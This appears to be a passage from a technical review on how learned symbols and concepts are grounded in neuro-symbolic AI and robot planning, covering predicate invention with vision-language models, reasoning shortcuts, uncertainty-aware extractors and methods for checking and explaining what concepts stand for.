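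A vision-language model proposes the predicates in response to three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model is shown situations where a skill worked and where it failed, and has to name a property that separates them. In the second, it is shown the scene before or after a successful action and has to describe what changed. In the third, it has to propose logical extensions of predicates the system already has. Liang and colleagues found that the models often had difficulty comparing successes with failures but were usually better at describing a change.

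To evaluate a predicate, the model receives the current picture, the previous picture, the last action and the predicate's previous value. Each object in the picture has a number on it. Knowing the last action helps when the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug, because a jug is probably in the gripper if that action was Pick(jug). The model's answer may therefore depend on what the robot has just done as well as on what the picture shows.

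The program then selects a small set of predicates. It learns operators from each candidate set and scores the set by how often the operators' preconditions agree with the recorded attempts, with a small penalty for each extra predicate. Suppose the robot has tried to lift ten blocks and succeeded with six. An operator without preconditions allows all ten attempts, so it is right about 60% of them. Adding a predicate that is true of exactly those six blocks as a precondition raises this to 100%. Once the robot has found enough successful plans, the program switches to the planning-time criterion of Silver, Chitnis and colleagues.

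To learn the final operators, the program groups successful actions as the robot of Li and Silver did, but it looks for the shortest preconditions that exclude the failures. For instance, its precondition for pouring coffee is that the jug contains coffee. With one cup, the robot always pours just after filling the jug in the machine, so a program that kept everything true before every success would also require the jug to be in the machine. With several cups, that requirement would make the robot keep returning the jug to the machine between cups.

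Finally, an ordinary planner uses the operators to find new plans, whose failures provide more data. In one run on the coffee task, the robot went from 800 failed plans to none in eight rounds. It had kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over five runs of 50 tasks each. The test tasks had more objects or more complex goals than the training tasks. The "features only" version could use recorded quantities such as positions, but neither queries about pictures nor predicates computed from other predicates.

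| Task | Learned predicates | Written by hand | Features only | No new predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover targets with blocks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Build towers | 96.0 | 94.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Cover targets, some blocks too heavy | 97.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Make and pour coffee | 65.3 | 99.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| Balance blocks to start a machine | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 25.3 |

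Liang and colleagues describe their success rates as near-perfect and similar to those of hand-written predicates. This is true of every task except coffee, where the system did slightly worse than the version without picture queries, although they say that version could not reliably tell whether the jug was in the machine. The full system outperformed one that asked a vision-language model for the whole plan. In the harder tasks, the latter often proposed impossible actions, such as taking a block from the middle of a stack.

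### Learning from a few demonstrations

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach on a real four-legged robot with an arm. Its system, pix2pred, learned from pictures of a person performing a task, taken before and after each named action. There were six demonstrations of clearing and wiping tables and ten of using a juicer. All the demonstrated actions succeeded, so the system had no failures to learn from.

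The vision-language model first proposes statements about the pictures, such as OnTop(apple, coffee table), along with at least one synonym and one antonym for each. The program then replaces the objects with types, which turns this statement into a predicate for any movable object and any table. In most tasks, the model proposed over 100 predicates.

The model then labels each predicate "true", "false" or "unknown" in every picture. The program treats "unknown" as "false", so a patty the model cannot classify counts as neither raw nor cooked. During training, the program also prompts the model to check its answers.

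A search repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves an estimate of planning performance, and stops when the improvement becomes too small. The system failed entirely when it skipped this search and kept every proposed predicate. When the vision-language model chose the subset itself, it picked useful predicates such as Cooked, but also redundant ones such as Raw, which it labelled inconsistently.

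The number of predicates matters partly because the planner needs a correct description of the whole scene. If the model judges each statement correctly with a probability of 0.98, and its errors are independent, it gets all of 20 statements right 67% of the time, but all of 100 statements right only 13% of the time. An error is harmless if the plan does not depend on that statement, but there is little reason to keep statements that no plan needs.

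In the simulated tasks, pix2pred accepts a precondition if it was true in at least 80% of the relevant examples, to limit the effect of labelling errors on the operators. With five examples, a necessary condition is still accepted if one label is wrong, but so is an irrelevant property that happened to be true in four of the five. Pix2pred also discards operators that describe very few examples.

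For a new task, the vision-language model labels the starting scene and an ordinary planner finds a sequence of skills. Athalye and colleagues tested five variations of each real-world task, with three starting situations for each variation, and counted how often the system produced a correct plan. On cleaning, pix2pred succeeded in all 15 cases, while a vision-language model that planned directly after seeing the same demonstrations succeeded in 11. On juicing, pix2pred succeeded in 10 and the other system in 5. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to combine steps from different demonstrations. Three attempts per variation is a small sample, however.

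The researchers found that all the real-world failures happened because the model gave predicates the wrong values for the scene at test time. The learned operators were good enough for these tasks.

### Corrections and questions

A person can also help determine the grounding directly. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a person comments on the robot's actions in ordinary language. If the robot proposes to pick up a coaster, the person might reply that the coaster is too large to grasp. GPT-4, a language model, extracts a new predicate, obj_graspable, and the fact that it is false of the coaster. It then writes a Python function that computes the predicate's truth value from the measured positions and sizes of objects.

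Sometimes the function's result differs from the person's judgement, which Han and colleagues call an *alignment error*. In one example, GPT-4 had written a function for "object a is on object b" that required a's horizontal extent to lie entirely within b's. A red block between 0 and 4 centimetres would not count as on a blue block between 2 and 6 centimetres. After feedback that the red block was on the blue one, GPT-4 changed the test to require only that the two extents overlap.

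The system needed between 17 and 55 comments per training run. Han and colleagues estimate that earlier methods, including the one by Li and Silver, needed at least 500 to 1,000 labels for each predicate. On the hardest simulated tests, which combined new objects with new goals, the system solved 73% of tasks, while another system that wrote its own checks in code without any feedback solved 38%.

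Other comparisons show that the learned predicates and preconditions contributed much more to the improvement than the switch to an ordinary planner did. A language model that planned from object positions alone solved none of the hardest tasks. It solved 34% when given a description of the scene in terms of the learned predicates, and 68% when also given the learned preconditions. On real robots the success rate was 40%, and the researchers attribute a sharp drop in one of the two tasks to failed movements.

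Han and colleagues also varied the wording of the feedback. One run produced a predicate called obj_small_enough and another produced obj_size_ok_for_gripper, but every run solved all the test tasks. The different names did no harm because each function was grounded correctly for these tasks.

A correction applies only to situations that actually occur, however. Two functions can agree on every arrangement the person has commented on and disagree on the next one. The robot that Li and Silver trained reduces this risk by creating ambiguous situations and asking about them. To measure its uncertainty, it averages the probabilities from several neural networks for each predicate. If the average probability that On(block1, block2) is true is p, the uncertainty is:

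−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The robot asks the expert whenever this value exceeds 0.05, which happens when the robot is less than about 99% sure. In three simulated environments, this strategy consistently outperformed six alternatives.

In this system, the name does not affect the classification, because the networks receive only measurements of the objects. The experiments assume that the expert always answers correctly. If all the networks confidently make the same mistake, the uncertainty is close to zero, so the robot does not ask the expert.

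### When the grounding does not match the name

Vision-language models can misjudge properties that seem easy to judge. For the task with heavy blocks, Liang and colleagues first planned to distinguish the blocks by material. The model proposed the sensible predicates IsWood and IsMetal, but its judgements were too inaccurate and inconsistent to be useful. It had the same problem with black and white blocks, and the researchers eventually switched to red and green. The model also could not reliably tell whether the coffee jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves.

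Better names do not necessarily help. In the juicing task, the model struggled to recognise whether a cup was under a particular outlet of the machine. Athalye and colleagues tried the names UnderWasteValve, ReadyToReceiveWaste and WithinWasteRegion without success. They then marked and labelled the regions on the table, which made the predicates usable. InsideWasteValveRegion may therefore depend on the markings and could fail in a kitchen without them.

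The operators that Liang and colleagues published for the coffee task show signs of similar errors. Two operators describe turning on the machine, and both require JugInMachine. One leaves this predicate true, while the other makes it false, which would mean that turning on the machine removes the jug. The vision-language model most likely labeled the predicate differently before and after the action. Because both operators have the same precondition, the planner can use whichever one predicts the effect its plan needs.

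Even code that works correctly can have a misleading name. The coffee system invented JugTilted and JugUpright. The function for JugTilted checks whether the jug's recorded rotation differs from zero, based on the assumption, stated in a code comment, that zero means upright. But if the jug starts at the wrong rotation, the robot must twist it before picking it up, so "upright" seems to mean turned the right way for the gripper. A jug standing normally on the table can therefore count as tilted.

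The same problem affects concept bottleneck models when a vision-language model supplies the concept labels. Debole and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that these labels can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task. They also found that the accuracy of the learned concepts did not correlate strongly with other measures of their quality. Wüst and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on Bongard problems, which are puzzles about finding the visual rule that separates two groups of drawings. The models often failed to recognise concepts as simple as a spiral, even when told which concept to look for.

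Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many examples. But if the model consistently labels shiny plastic as metal, a network trained on those labels will learn to do the same, and more labels from the same model won't correct it. (The robot systems above used models from 2023 to early 2025, so newer models probably make fewer of these errors.)

### Good plans for the wrong reason

A predicate can also match its name and still have the wrong role in an operator. In the heavy-blocks task, the black blocks were the light ones, and the operators that Liang and colleagues published let the robot pick up a block only if IsBlack is true. The predicate may detect black blocks perfectly, but a block's colour does not make it light enough to lift.

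The selection procedure favours properties that the model can recognise and that predict success, whether or not they cause it. In the earlier example with ten attempts, IsBlack would score 100%, and so would a predicate called IsLight if the model could judge weight from a picture. If the model judged weight less reliably than colour, the procedure would choose IsBlack. With different blocks, a robot using IsBlack would try to lift a heavy black one but not a light red one.

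The operators that Athalye and colleagues published for the juicer probably contain a real-world example of a false precondition. The operator for placing a cup under the waste outlet requires the cup to satisfy IsPlastic, but the operator for the juice outlet does not. Nothing about the task explains the difference. In this task the program kept only preconditions that were true in every relevant example, and the person may have used a plastic cup under the waste outlet each time. Without a failure or a demonstration with a glass cup, the data cannot show that the material is irrelevant. VisualPredicator can sometimes remove such a precondition, because it prefers shorter preconditions and the robot can try the action when the precondition isn't met.

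The coffee model from pix2pred is stranger. Its operator for pouring the first cup requires JugFilled and then makes it false. Its operator for pouring another cup requires, instead of JugFilled, that a different cup is full and satisfies CupReceivingLiquid. The second pour makes CupReceivingLiquid false for the first cup and true for the second.

In practice, CupReceivingLiquid marks the cup that the robot filled most recently. This lets the planner fill several cups from a jug that it no longer represents as filled. Only one of the five demonstrations showed two cups, so there is very little evidence for the operator for later cups. If the jug were empty after the first cup, the planner would still predict that the next pour would work.

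The published model for the simulated kitchen contains no predicate proposed in words. The search kept only a test of whether a burner's recorded height exceeds 1.59, which becomes true when the robot turns the knob. This test was enough to plan the task's two actions, and the search did not favor predicates with readable names.

### Translating the whole problem

A language model can also translate a whole problem into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a solver. For planning, the usual language is PDDL, where a file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. InterPreT uses GPT-4 to translate instructions into goals, such as "Stack red block on coaster" into obj_on_obj(red block, coaster). Han and colleagues found this translation robust when they gave the model a few examples.

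A translation can fail in three ways. The solver may be unable to parse it, the problem it describes may have no solution, or it may describe a different problem from the one the person had in mind. The solver detects the first two failures, but in the third case it returns an answer that looks normal.

Suppose a person asks a robot to wipe the table and put the eraser back in the bin. A correct goal has two parts:

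Wiped(table) ∧ InsideContainer(eraser, bin)

If the translation omits the second part, the file is still valid and the planner finds a shorter plan. The robot wipes the table and stops with the eraser in its gripper. The mistake is in the goal, so it can happen even when every symbol is perfectly grounded and every step of the plan is correct.

The same thing can happen in logic. "Only trained staff may enter" means that anyone who may enter is trained:

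MayEnter(x) → Trained(x)

A model might reverse the arrow. If we then add that Ana is trained, the solver validly concludes from the reversed rule that she may enter. The original sentence does not support this conclusion, since there may be other requirements for entry.

Zuo and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for translating English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Their program checks whether a translation is equivalent to a correct version, so harmless differences in wording or order don't count as errors. They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A planner could read 96.1% of its translations, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 70% were solvable but wrong. Newer models may do much better, but checking only whether the planner finds a solution would not show whether they do.

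## How can one find out what a learned concept stands for?

The best evidence of which grounding a trained extractor has learned comes from testing it on pictures in which people have labelled the concepts. Correct answers cannot show this, and neither can counting shortcuts before training. Labelling enough pictures for training may be too expensive, but a test needs far fewer.

### Checking concepts against labels

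Suppose an engineer tests the car's extractor on 400 labelled pictures, 100 for each combination of red light and pedestrian. The extractor has learned to output "red light" for both and never outputs "pedestrian". A *confusion matrix* counts how often each true combination (rows) led to each output (columns):

| True combination | Neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
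| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the fault, because every picture with only a pedestrian is in the column for red lights. Accuracy per concept is less informative. "Red light" is right in 300 of the 400 pictures (75%) and "pedestrian" in 200 (50%). In real traffic, the second figure could be misleadingly high. If 5% of pictures show a pedestrian, an output that is always off is right 95% of the time. Its F1 score is zero because it detects no pedestrians, but F1 doesn't show what the extractor outputs instead.

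With 21 yes-or-no concepts, the full matrix would have about two million rows, so an engineer would normally make a two-by-two table for each concept. In the example, the table for "red light" contains 100 false alarms, but it does not show that they are all pictures of pedestrians. To find that out, the engineer has to compare each output with the labels for all 21 concepts, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 tables.

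Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide software for such tests, including a measure of how far an extractor merges different concepts. This measure, *collapse*, is:

collapse = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of possible concept values, and p is the number of confusion matrix columns that contain a nonzero entry. The example has four possible combinations and uses two columns, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A network that reads all ten digits as 0 has a collapse of 0.9.

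If the extractor instead swaps the two concepts, it outputs "pedestrian" for every red light and "red light" for every pedestrian. All four columns are then in use, so the collapse is 0, as for a perfect extractor, even though each concept is right in only half of the pictures. A few rare outputs can also change the measure a lot. If one of the 400 pictures in the first example had been in the "pedestrian only" column, the collapse would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

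### Matching concepts to names after training

If an extractor has swapped two concepts, an engineer can easily repair it by exchanging the names of its outputs, and can then safely reuse it in the ambulance. The engineer first has to know which output belongs to which concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) shows how to work this out from a small number of labels.

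They start with a network that has learned to describe pictures by a list of numbers, without concept labels. They assume that each number corresponds to exactly one concept, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. For each concept, their method fits a formula that predicts the human labels from all the learned numbers. It chooses the weights in the formula to minimise:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

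The penalty, whose strength λ the engineer chooses, pushes the weights of irrelevant numbers towards zero. Here is an invented example of the weights that might remain:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both concepts have their largest weight on the second number, but they cannot both correspond to it. The method therefore picks the one-to-one assignment with the largest total weight. Matching "red light" to the second number and "pedestrian" to the first gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, while the reverse gives 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

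Fokkema and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the right assignment is very likely. The number of labels needed grows only slowly with the number of concepts. In the simplest version of their formula, with a 5% risk of error, going from 10 concepts to 100 requires about 40% more labels. The proof assumes that correlations between the learned numbers are below about 0.07. Correlations between real concepts are rarely that low, but the method also worked in experiments with stronger correlations.

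One experiment used computer-generated images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table gives the results for one of the networks, using a version of the method that allows curved relationships. The last column shows how much of the variation in a concept its matched number explained, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average.

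| Labelled images | Wrong matches | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | −0.33 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.55 |

A hundred labels were enough to find nearly every match. But even with 10,000 labels, the matched outputs explained only about half of the variation in the concepts. Replacing the formula with small neural networks raised this fraction to 0.65 but took much more computation. So an output may be the best match for "rotation" and still measure it poorly.

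Matching also depends on the concepts being right apart from their order and the labels of their values. Marconato and colleagues point out that it cannot work if the extractor has merged concepts. If a network outputs 6 for two different digits, renaming that output will not separate them. Renaming a "red light" concept that also covers pedestrians will not separate the two either. One-to-one matching can fail even when no information is missing. If LatPlan uses one bit for the left light and the other for whether the lights differ, neither bit alone stands for the right light.

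### Comparing several extractors

An easy test that needs no concept labels is to check a system's answers on new combinations of concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* tested systems that had learned to add certain pairs of digits from 0 to 4. They got at least 90% of those sums right, but their accuracy on pairs absent from training was barely above zero, so their concepts had to be wrong. The test cannot detect a shortcut that gives the right answer for every combination, such as inverting both bits in XOR.

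A second method is to train several extractors until they all answer accurately, and then compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts and every extractor fits the answers perfectly, their concepts must agree. Disagreement is therefore a clear warning, although it does not show which extractor is right, if any. Agreement is weaker evidence because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut. For example, if a network reads each XOR bit separately, two readings fit the data. Even if training picks each reading half the time, five extractors will all agree in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of cases. If training favours one reading, they will agree more often.

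BEARS makes the extractors disagree on purpose wherever the answers allow it. It trains them one after another, and each new extractor maximises:

fit to the answers + γ₁ × (distance from the group's average) + γ₂ × (its own uncertainty)

The engineer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose that, for a picture of a pedestrian, the first extractor assigns probability 1 to the reading "only a red light". If the second extractor does the same, its distance from their average is 0. If the second assigns probability 1 to "only a pedestrian", the average gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and the distance is log 2, or about 0.69. Both readings entail "stop", so the second extractor can receive this reward without losing accuracy. For a picture of a clear road, it can't receive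 the reward without losing accuracy, because only the reading "neither" entails "go".

The system then averages all the extractors. Its answers remain correct, but its output now shows uncertainty about the concepts that the answers do not determine, so a reader can see that "red light" and "pedestrian" are unreliable.

To test this, the researchers measured the gap between how confident a system was in its concepts and how often it was right. If a system is 90% sure of each of 100 readings and 60 are correct, the gap is 0.3. The table shows the average gap for the task with the digits 0 to 4.

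| Method | Training sums, alone | Training sums, with BEARS | New sums, alone | New sums, with BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The training sums in this task determine the meaning of 0 but not of the other four digits. BEARS was appropriately confident about 0 and uncertain about the rest. An ordinary group of extractors, trained with a diversity reward that ignored the rules, reduced the gap on the training sums only to between 0.64 and 0.69. This suggests that comparing a few ordinary training runs will miss many shortcuts.

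On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's gap from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts taken together. For the concepts relevant to going forward or stopping, the gap fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Groups of 5 to 10 extractors were enough in these experiments, but training time grows in proportion to group size.

The model's uncertainty can also help people decide what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers first trained DeepProbLog with labels for ten red squares, then added labels for the objects it was least certain about. With BEARS, it identified over 90% of concepts correctly after 50 additional labels. Without BEARS, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because its confidence was just as high for wrong concepts as for right ones.

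### Why independent concepts cannot express doubt

A single extractor could in principle express the same doubt as a group. Most extractors cannot, because they treat the concepts in a picture as independent. Take an XOR input whose true bits are 1 and 0. The label is 1, which fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an extractor that recognised the ambiguity would give each pair a probability of 0.5. This means that each bit, considered alone, has a probability of 0.5 of being 1. But if the extractor multiplies these probabilities, it gets a different distribution:

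| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended doubt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability is now on pairs that give the wrong answer, which training penalises. If r and q are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the probability of the right answer is r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q. This equals 1 only when one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. Training therefore pushes the extractor to be certain of one pair, but nothing in the data ensures that this pair is correct. Marconato and colleagues report that the same limitation holds for most rules.

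BEARS avoids the problem by averaging its extractors' probabilities for whole pairs, even though each extractor treats the bits as independent. If one extractor is certain of (1, 0) and another of (0, 1), the average is exactly the first row of the table. Averaging each bit separately and then multiplying the results would give the second row.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, get the same result from a single extractor that fills in the concepts in steps. It starts with both bits hidden, (?, ?), and gives each value of each bit a probability of 0.5. It then draws a value for one bit, say 1 for the first. The network receives the picture again together with (1, ?), and it can now predict with certainty that the second bit is 0. Half of the time the first draw is 0 instead, and the network completes it to (0, 1). The predictions within each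 step are independent, but each step depends on the values already filled in, so the wrong pairs never occur. (If the extractor drew both bits in the same step, they would occur half of the time.)

Training such an extractor is harder because nobody has labelled the bits. The program first draws a pair that entails the correct answer, using the network's own current probabilities. It then hides some of the values, and the loss combines three aims:

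- The network should restore the hidden values.
- The concepts it predicts from the partly hidden pair should entail the correct answer. This part uses the same sum over concept vectors as DeepProbLog.
- The drawn pairs should vary as much as possible, so that they cover all the readings that fit the answer.

Sampling a concept vector that entails the answer is NP-hard in general, so larger tasks need either a compact circuit for the rules or an approximation. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the method matches or improves on BEARS in how closely its confidence tracks its accuracy and in the quality of its concepts on new kinds of input. Some of the same researchers worked on the overview and both methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

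### Looking at the inputs and inside the network

Doubt shows that a concept is unreliable, but not what activates it. *Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One of them, Grad-CAM, uses gradients to produce a heat map over the picture. If the heat map for "red light" covers a person, something is clearly wrong. A heat map over the traffic light is less conclusive, because the network might be responding to the red lamp, the box around it or the pole.

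Heat maps can also mislead. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that some attribution methods are unstable, and that changing the supposedly important features does not always change the network's decision. So a plausible heat map is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

A probe like those that found chess concepts in AlphaZero might detect pedestrians very accurately inside the car's network even though the "pedestrian" output is always off. The extractor would then distinguish people from red lights internally but fail to pass the distinction on to the reasoner. This would be useful to know because a few labels might be enough to correct the output, but it would not show what the existing output stands for.

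A related method, TCAV, tests how sensitive an output is to a concept. An engineer collects example pictures of the concept and finds the direction in the network's activity that separates them from other pictures. They then measure how a small step in that direction changes the output. The result depends on the examples. If most of the example pedestrians are on zebra crossings, the direction may partly represent the crossings.

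Probes and TCAV both need a person to suggest the concept. Dalal and colleagues instead automatically search for names for the neurons in a network trained to classify scenes. They use a logic procedure called *Concept Induction* to search about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for one that describes the pictures that activate a neuron. One could apply the same idea to an unnamed output, such as one of LatPlan's bits.

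Dalal and colleagues stress that a neuron should respond to pictures that fit its name and not to many others. Suppose a neuron is named "sky", and 100 of 1,000 pictures show the sky. If the neuron responds to 95 of those and to 270 of the other 900, it detects 95% of skies, but only 95 of its 365 responses, or 26%, are to pictures with sky. Dalal and colleagues therefore attach to each name an estimate of how likely it is to be correct when the neuron responds.

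Such an estimate holds only for similar collections of pictures. If half of the pictures showed the sky and the neuron behaved the same way, 76% of its responses would be correct. A single neuron may also have no good name. Dalal and colleagues expect that neurons react to various things and that groups of neurons that are active together often represent specific information.

Someone using any of these methods can mistake a coincidence for a grounding. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a "cow" concept that may depend on mountains because it was trained on pictures from Switzerland. A causal test distinguishes a coincidence from a grounding by changing one thing at a time. An engineer could remove the cow from a picture, leave the mountains and check whether the output changes. One version, the *causal concept effect*, averages the change in output over many pictures that a generative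 model has edited.

In the car example, the engineer would remove the pedestrian from the image. If the "red light" output then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the pedestrian was activating it. This is stronger evidence than a heat map or a probe, but only if the edit changes nothing else. A generative model may also alter the road or leave a smudge where the person stood. A simulator avoids this by rendering the same street with and without the person, although the result may not carry over to real photographs. Each test also covers only the change someone thought to make. The "red light" output might also respond to brake lights, which removing pedestrians would not reveal.

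### Do people understand the concepts as intended?

Even a well-grounded concept can mislead people if they understand its name differently, and there is little evidence on how often this happens. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. They found that few involved human participants and that evaluation methods varied widely.

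Dalal and colleagues did recruit people online, and used data from one experiment to check their estimates of how reliable the neuron names are. In another, people rated how meaningful different explanations were. Explanations written by people did best, and those from the language model GPT-4 were easier to understand than those from Concept Induction. But a name can be easy to understand and still be wrong for the neuron, so these ratings are not evidence about grounding.

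A more direct test would be to give people a concept's name and ask them to predict which new pictures will activate it. If their predictions were poor, either the name or the grounding would need to change. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess puzzles comes closest, but the players learned each concept from examples rather than from a name.

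## How does one trace what the reasoner does with a concept?

Labelled pictures and edited scenes can show what turns a symbol on, but one has to examine the reasoner to find out how it uses the symbol. This is usually easier, because people wrote the reasoner's rules and can work out their consequences.

### Which distinctions the rules use

Let us write the car's concept vectors as two digits, the first for "red light" and the second for "pedestrian". The rule gives "go" for 00 and "stop" for the other three, so the reasoner sorts the four vectors into two classes:

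{00} and {01, 10, 11}

Two vectors belong to the same class if replacing one with the other never changes an answer. For the ambulance from the earlier examples, the rule is:

stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ (red light ∧ ¬emergency)

Suppose the driver sets "emergency" with a switch, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The answers are then:

| Vector | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | go | go |
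| 10 | stop | go |
| 01 | stop | stop |
| 11 | stop | stop |

There are now three classes: {00}, {10} and {01, 11}.

An extractor's error can affect the answer only if it confuses vectors from different classes. The ambulance's classes are smaller, which is why only four of the car's 27 fitting remappings also work for it. An extractor that outputs 10 for a pedestrian stays within one class under the car's rule but crosses into another under the ambulance's rule, where the error can affect the answer.

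The ambulance's rule still doesn't separate 01 from 11. If an engineer adds a rule that the engine switches off at red lights, each vector has its own class, and only the correct reading fits. As long as the old rules remain, a new rule can split classes but never merge them.

### Which concepts settle an answer

With 21 concepts there are too many vectors to list, but one can still explain a single decision by its *minimal sufficient reasons*. Each is a set of concept values that guarantees the answer whatever values the other concepts take, and removing any value from the set breaks the guarantee. The table lists all such reasons for the two vehicles.

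| Vector | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Go: no red light and no pedestrian | Go: no pedestrian and no red light, or no pedestrian and an emergency |
| 10 | Stop: red light | Go: no pedestrian and an emergency |
| 01 | Stop: pedestrian | Stop: pedestrian |
| 11 | Stop: red light, or pedestrian | Stop: pedestrian |

To find one of these reasons, a program starts with all the values and tries dropping each in turn. It leaves a value out if the remaining ones still guarantee the answer. For 21 concepts, this takes 21 checks. The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the values. For the car and the vector 11, it drops whichever of "red light" and "pedestrian" it tries first and keeps the other.

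Another test is to flip one concept and see whether the answer changes. If only "red light" is on (10), turning it off changes the car's answer from "stop" to "go". If both concepts are on (11), turning off either one alone changes nothing, so someone who flipped only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes a system that can give both a set of values that justifies the answer and an "even if" statement. For 11, that statement might be "even if there were no red light, the answer would still be stop".

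Flipping also works with probabilities. In the earlier example with "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2, changing "red light" from 0 to 1 raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8, and changing "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.1. These changes equal the derivatives that DeepProbLog uses in training. But a flip can produce a combination that never occurs, such as a red and a green light together. A learned predictor may also respond to other information that has leaked into the concept's value.

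### From the answer back to the pixels

A sufficient reason explains the answer in terms of concepts. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the explanation to the pixels. Its method first finds a minimal sufficient reason for the reasoner's decision, then explains only the network outputs that appear in that reason.

In one of their examples, six images of handwritten binary digits form the numbers 000 and 101, and the system has to decide whether the first is greater. It correctly answers no. To explain this, the program assumes the opposite:

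4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z

It then looks for the smallest set of recognised digits that contradicts this assumption. The two leading digits are enough. If a = 0, the first number is at most 3, and if x = 1, the second is at least 4. (The three zeros of the first number are also a minimal sufficient reason, because 0 is not greater than any of the possible numbers, but this reason is longer.)

Next, the program goes through the pixels in each leading digit's image one by one, dropping each pixel unless the network's output could then change. Marabou, a neural network verifier, does these checks. As long as the kept pixels don't change, the system gives the same answer whatever values the other pixels take.

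Paul and colleagues tested the method on systems written in Scallop. They compared it with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each pixel's contribution, applied to the same systems as a whole. The table gives averages.

| Task | Images in the symbolic reason | Pixels, formal method | Time | Pixels, SHAP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two three-digit binary numbers | 42% of 6 | 23% | 2 minutes | 9% | 9 minutes |
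| Match a pattern in ten binary digits | 31% of 10 | 18% | 3 minutes | 6% | 26 minutes |
| Find the shortest path on a five-by-five grid | 18% of 25 | 16% | 8 minutes | 5% | 21 hours |

SHAP selected fewer pixels but scattered them over all the images, including ones that did not affect the answer. A compromise method finds the symbolic reason first, then applies SHAP only to the relevant images. It took about a second and selected about as many pixels as the formal method, but lacks the formal method's guarantee. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the symbolic step.

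The formal step is practical only for small networks, such as the digit recogniser, which had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The explanation also depends on the order in which the program drops pixels. If it starts at the top of an image, most of the remaining pixels are near the bottom. The researchers therefore dropped dark pixels and those near the edge first, which made the explanations look better. So a sensible-looking explanation partly reflects the order they chose.

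The method also assumes that each network output comes from a separate image, but the car gets both concepts from one picture. Together, the pixels that guarantee each concept would still guarantee the answer, but they might no longer be a minimal set.

### Reading proofs and plans

A *proof trace* lists the facts and rules that led to an answer. Stan and colleagues mention that the early medical program MYCIN could already show which rules had led to a diagnosis. For the car, the trace can be as short as "red light is on, and a red light means stop".

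When a reasoner uses probabilities, one answer may have many proofs. Two digits can add up to 17 in two ways, but five digits can do so in 4,335 ways, and each way adds to the probability of the answer. An engineer can display only the most probable proofs, as Scallop does with its setting k. Richards and colleagues found that k had little or no effect on robustness and similar measures in many of their tasks, so a short trace need not make the system less reliable. It may still mislead readers, because it can omit a proof that is almost as probable as the one it shows. If "red light" has a probability of 0.60 and "pedestrian" 0.55, a trace with one proof mentions only the red light.

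In some systems, a person can read the steps of a proof but not the reasons for them. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) gives the example of NLProlog, whose proof steps consist of readable predicates. Within each step, NLProlog compares pieces of text by turning them into lists of numbers, and this comparison is opaque.

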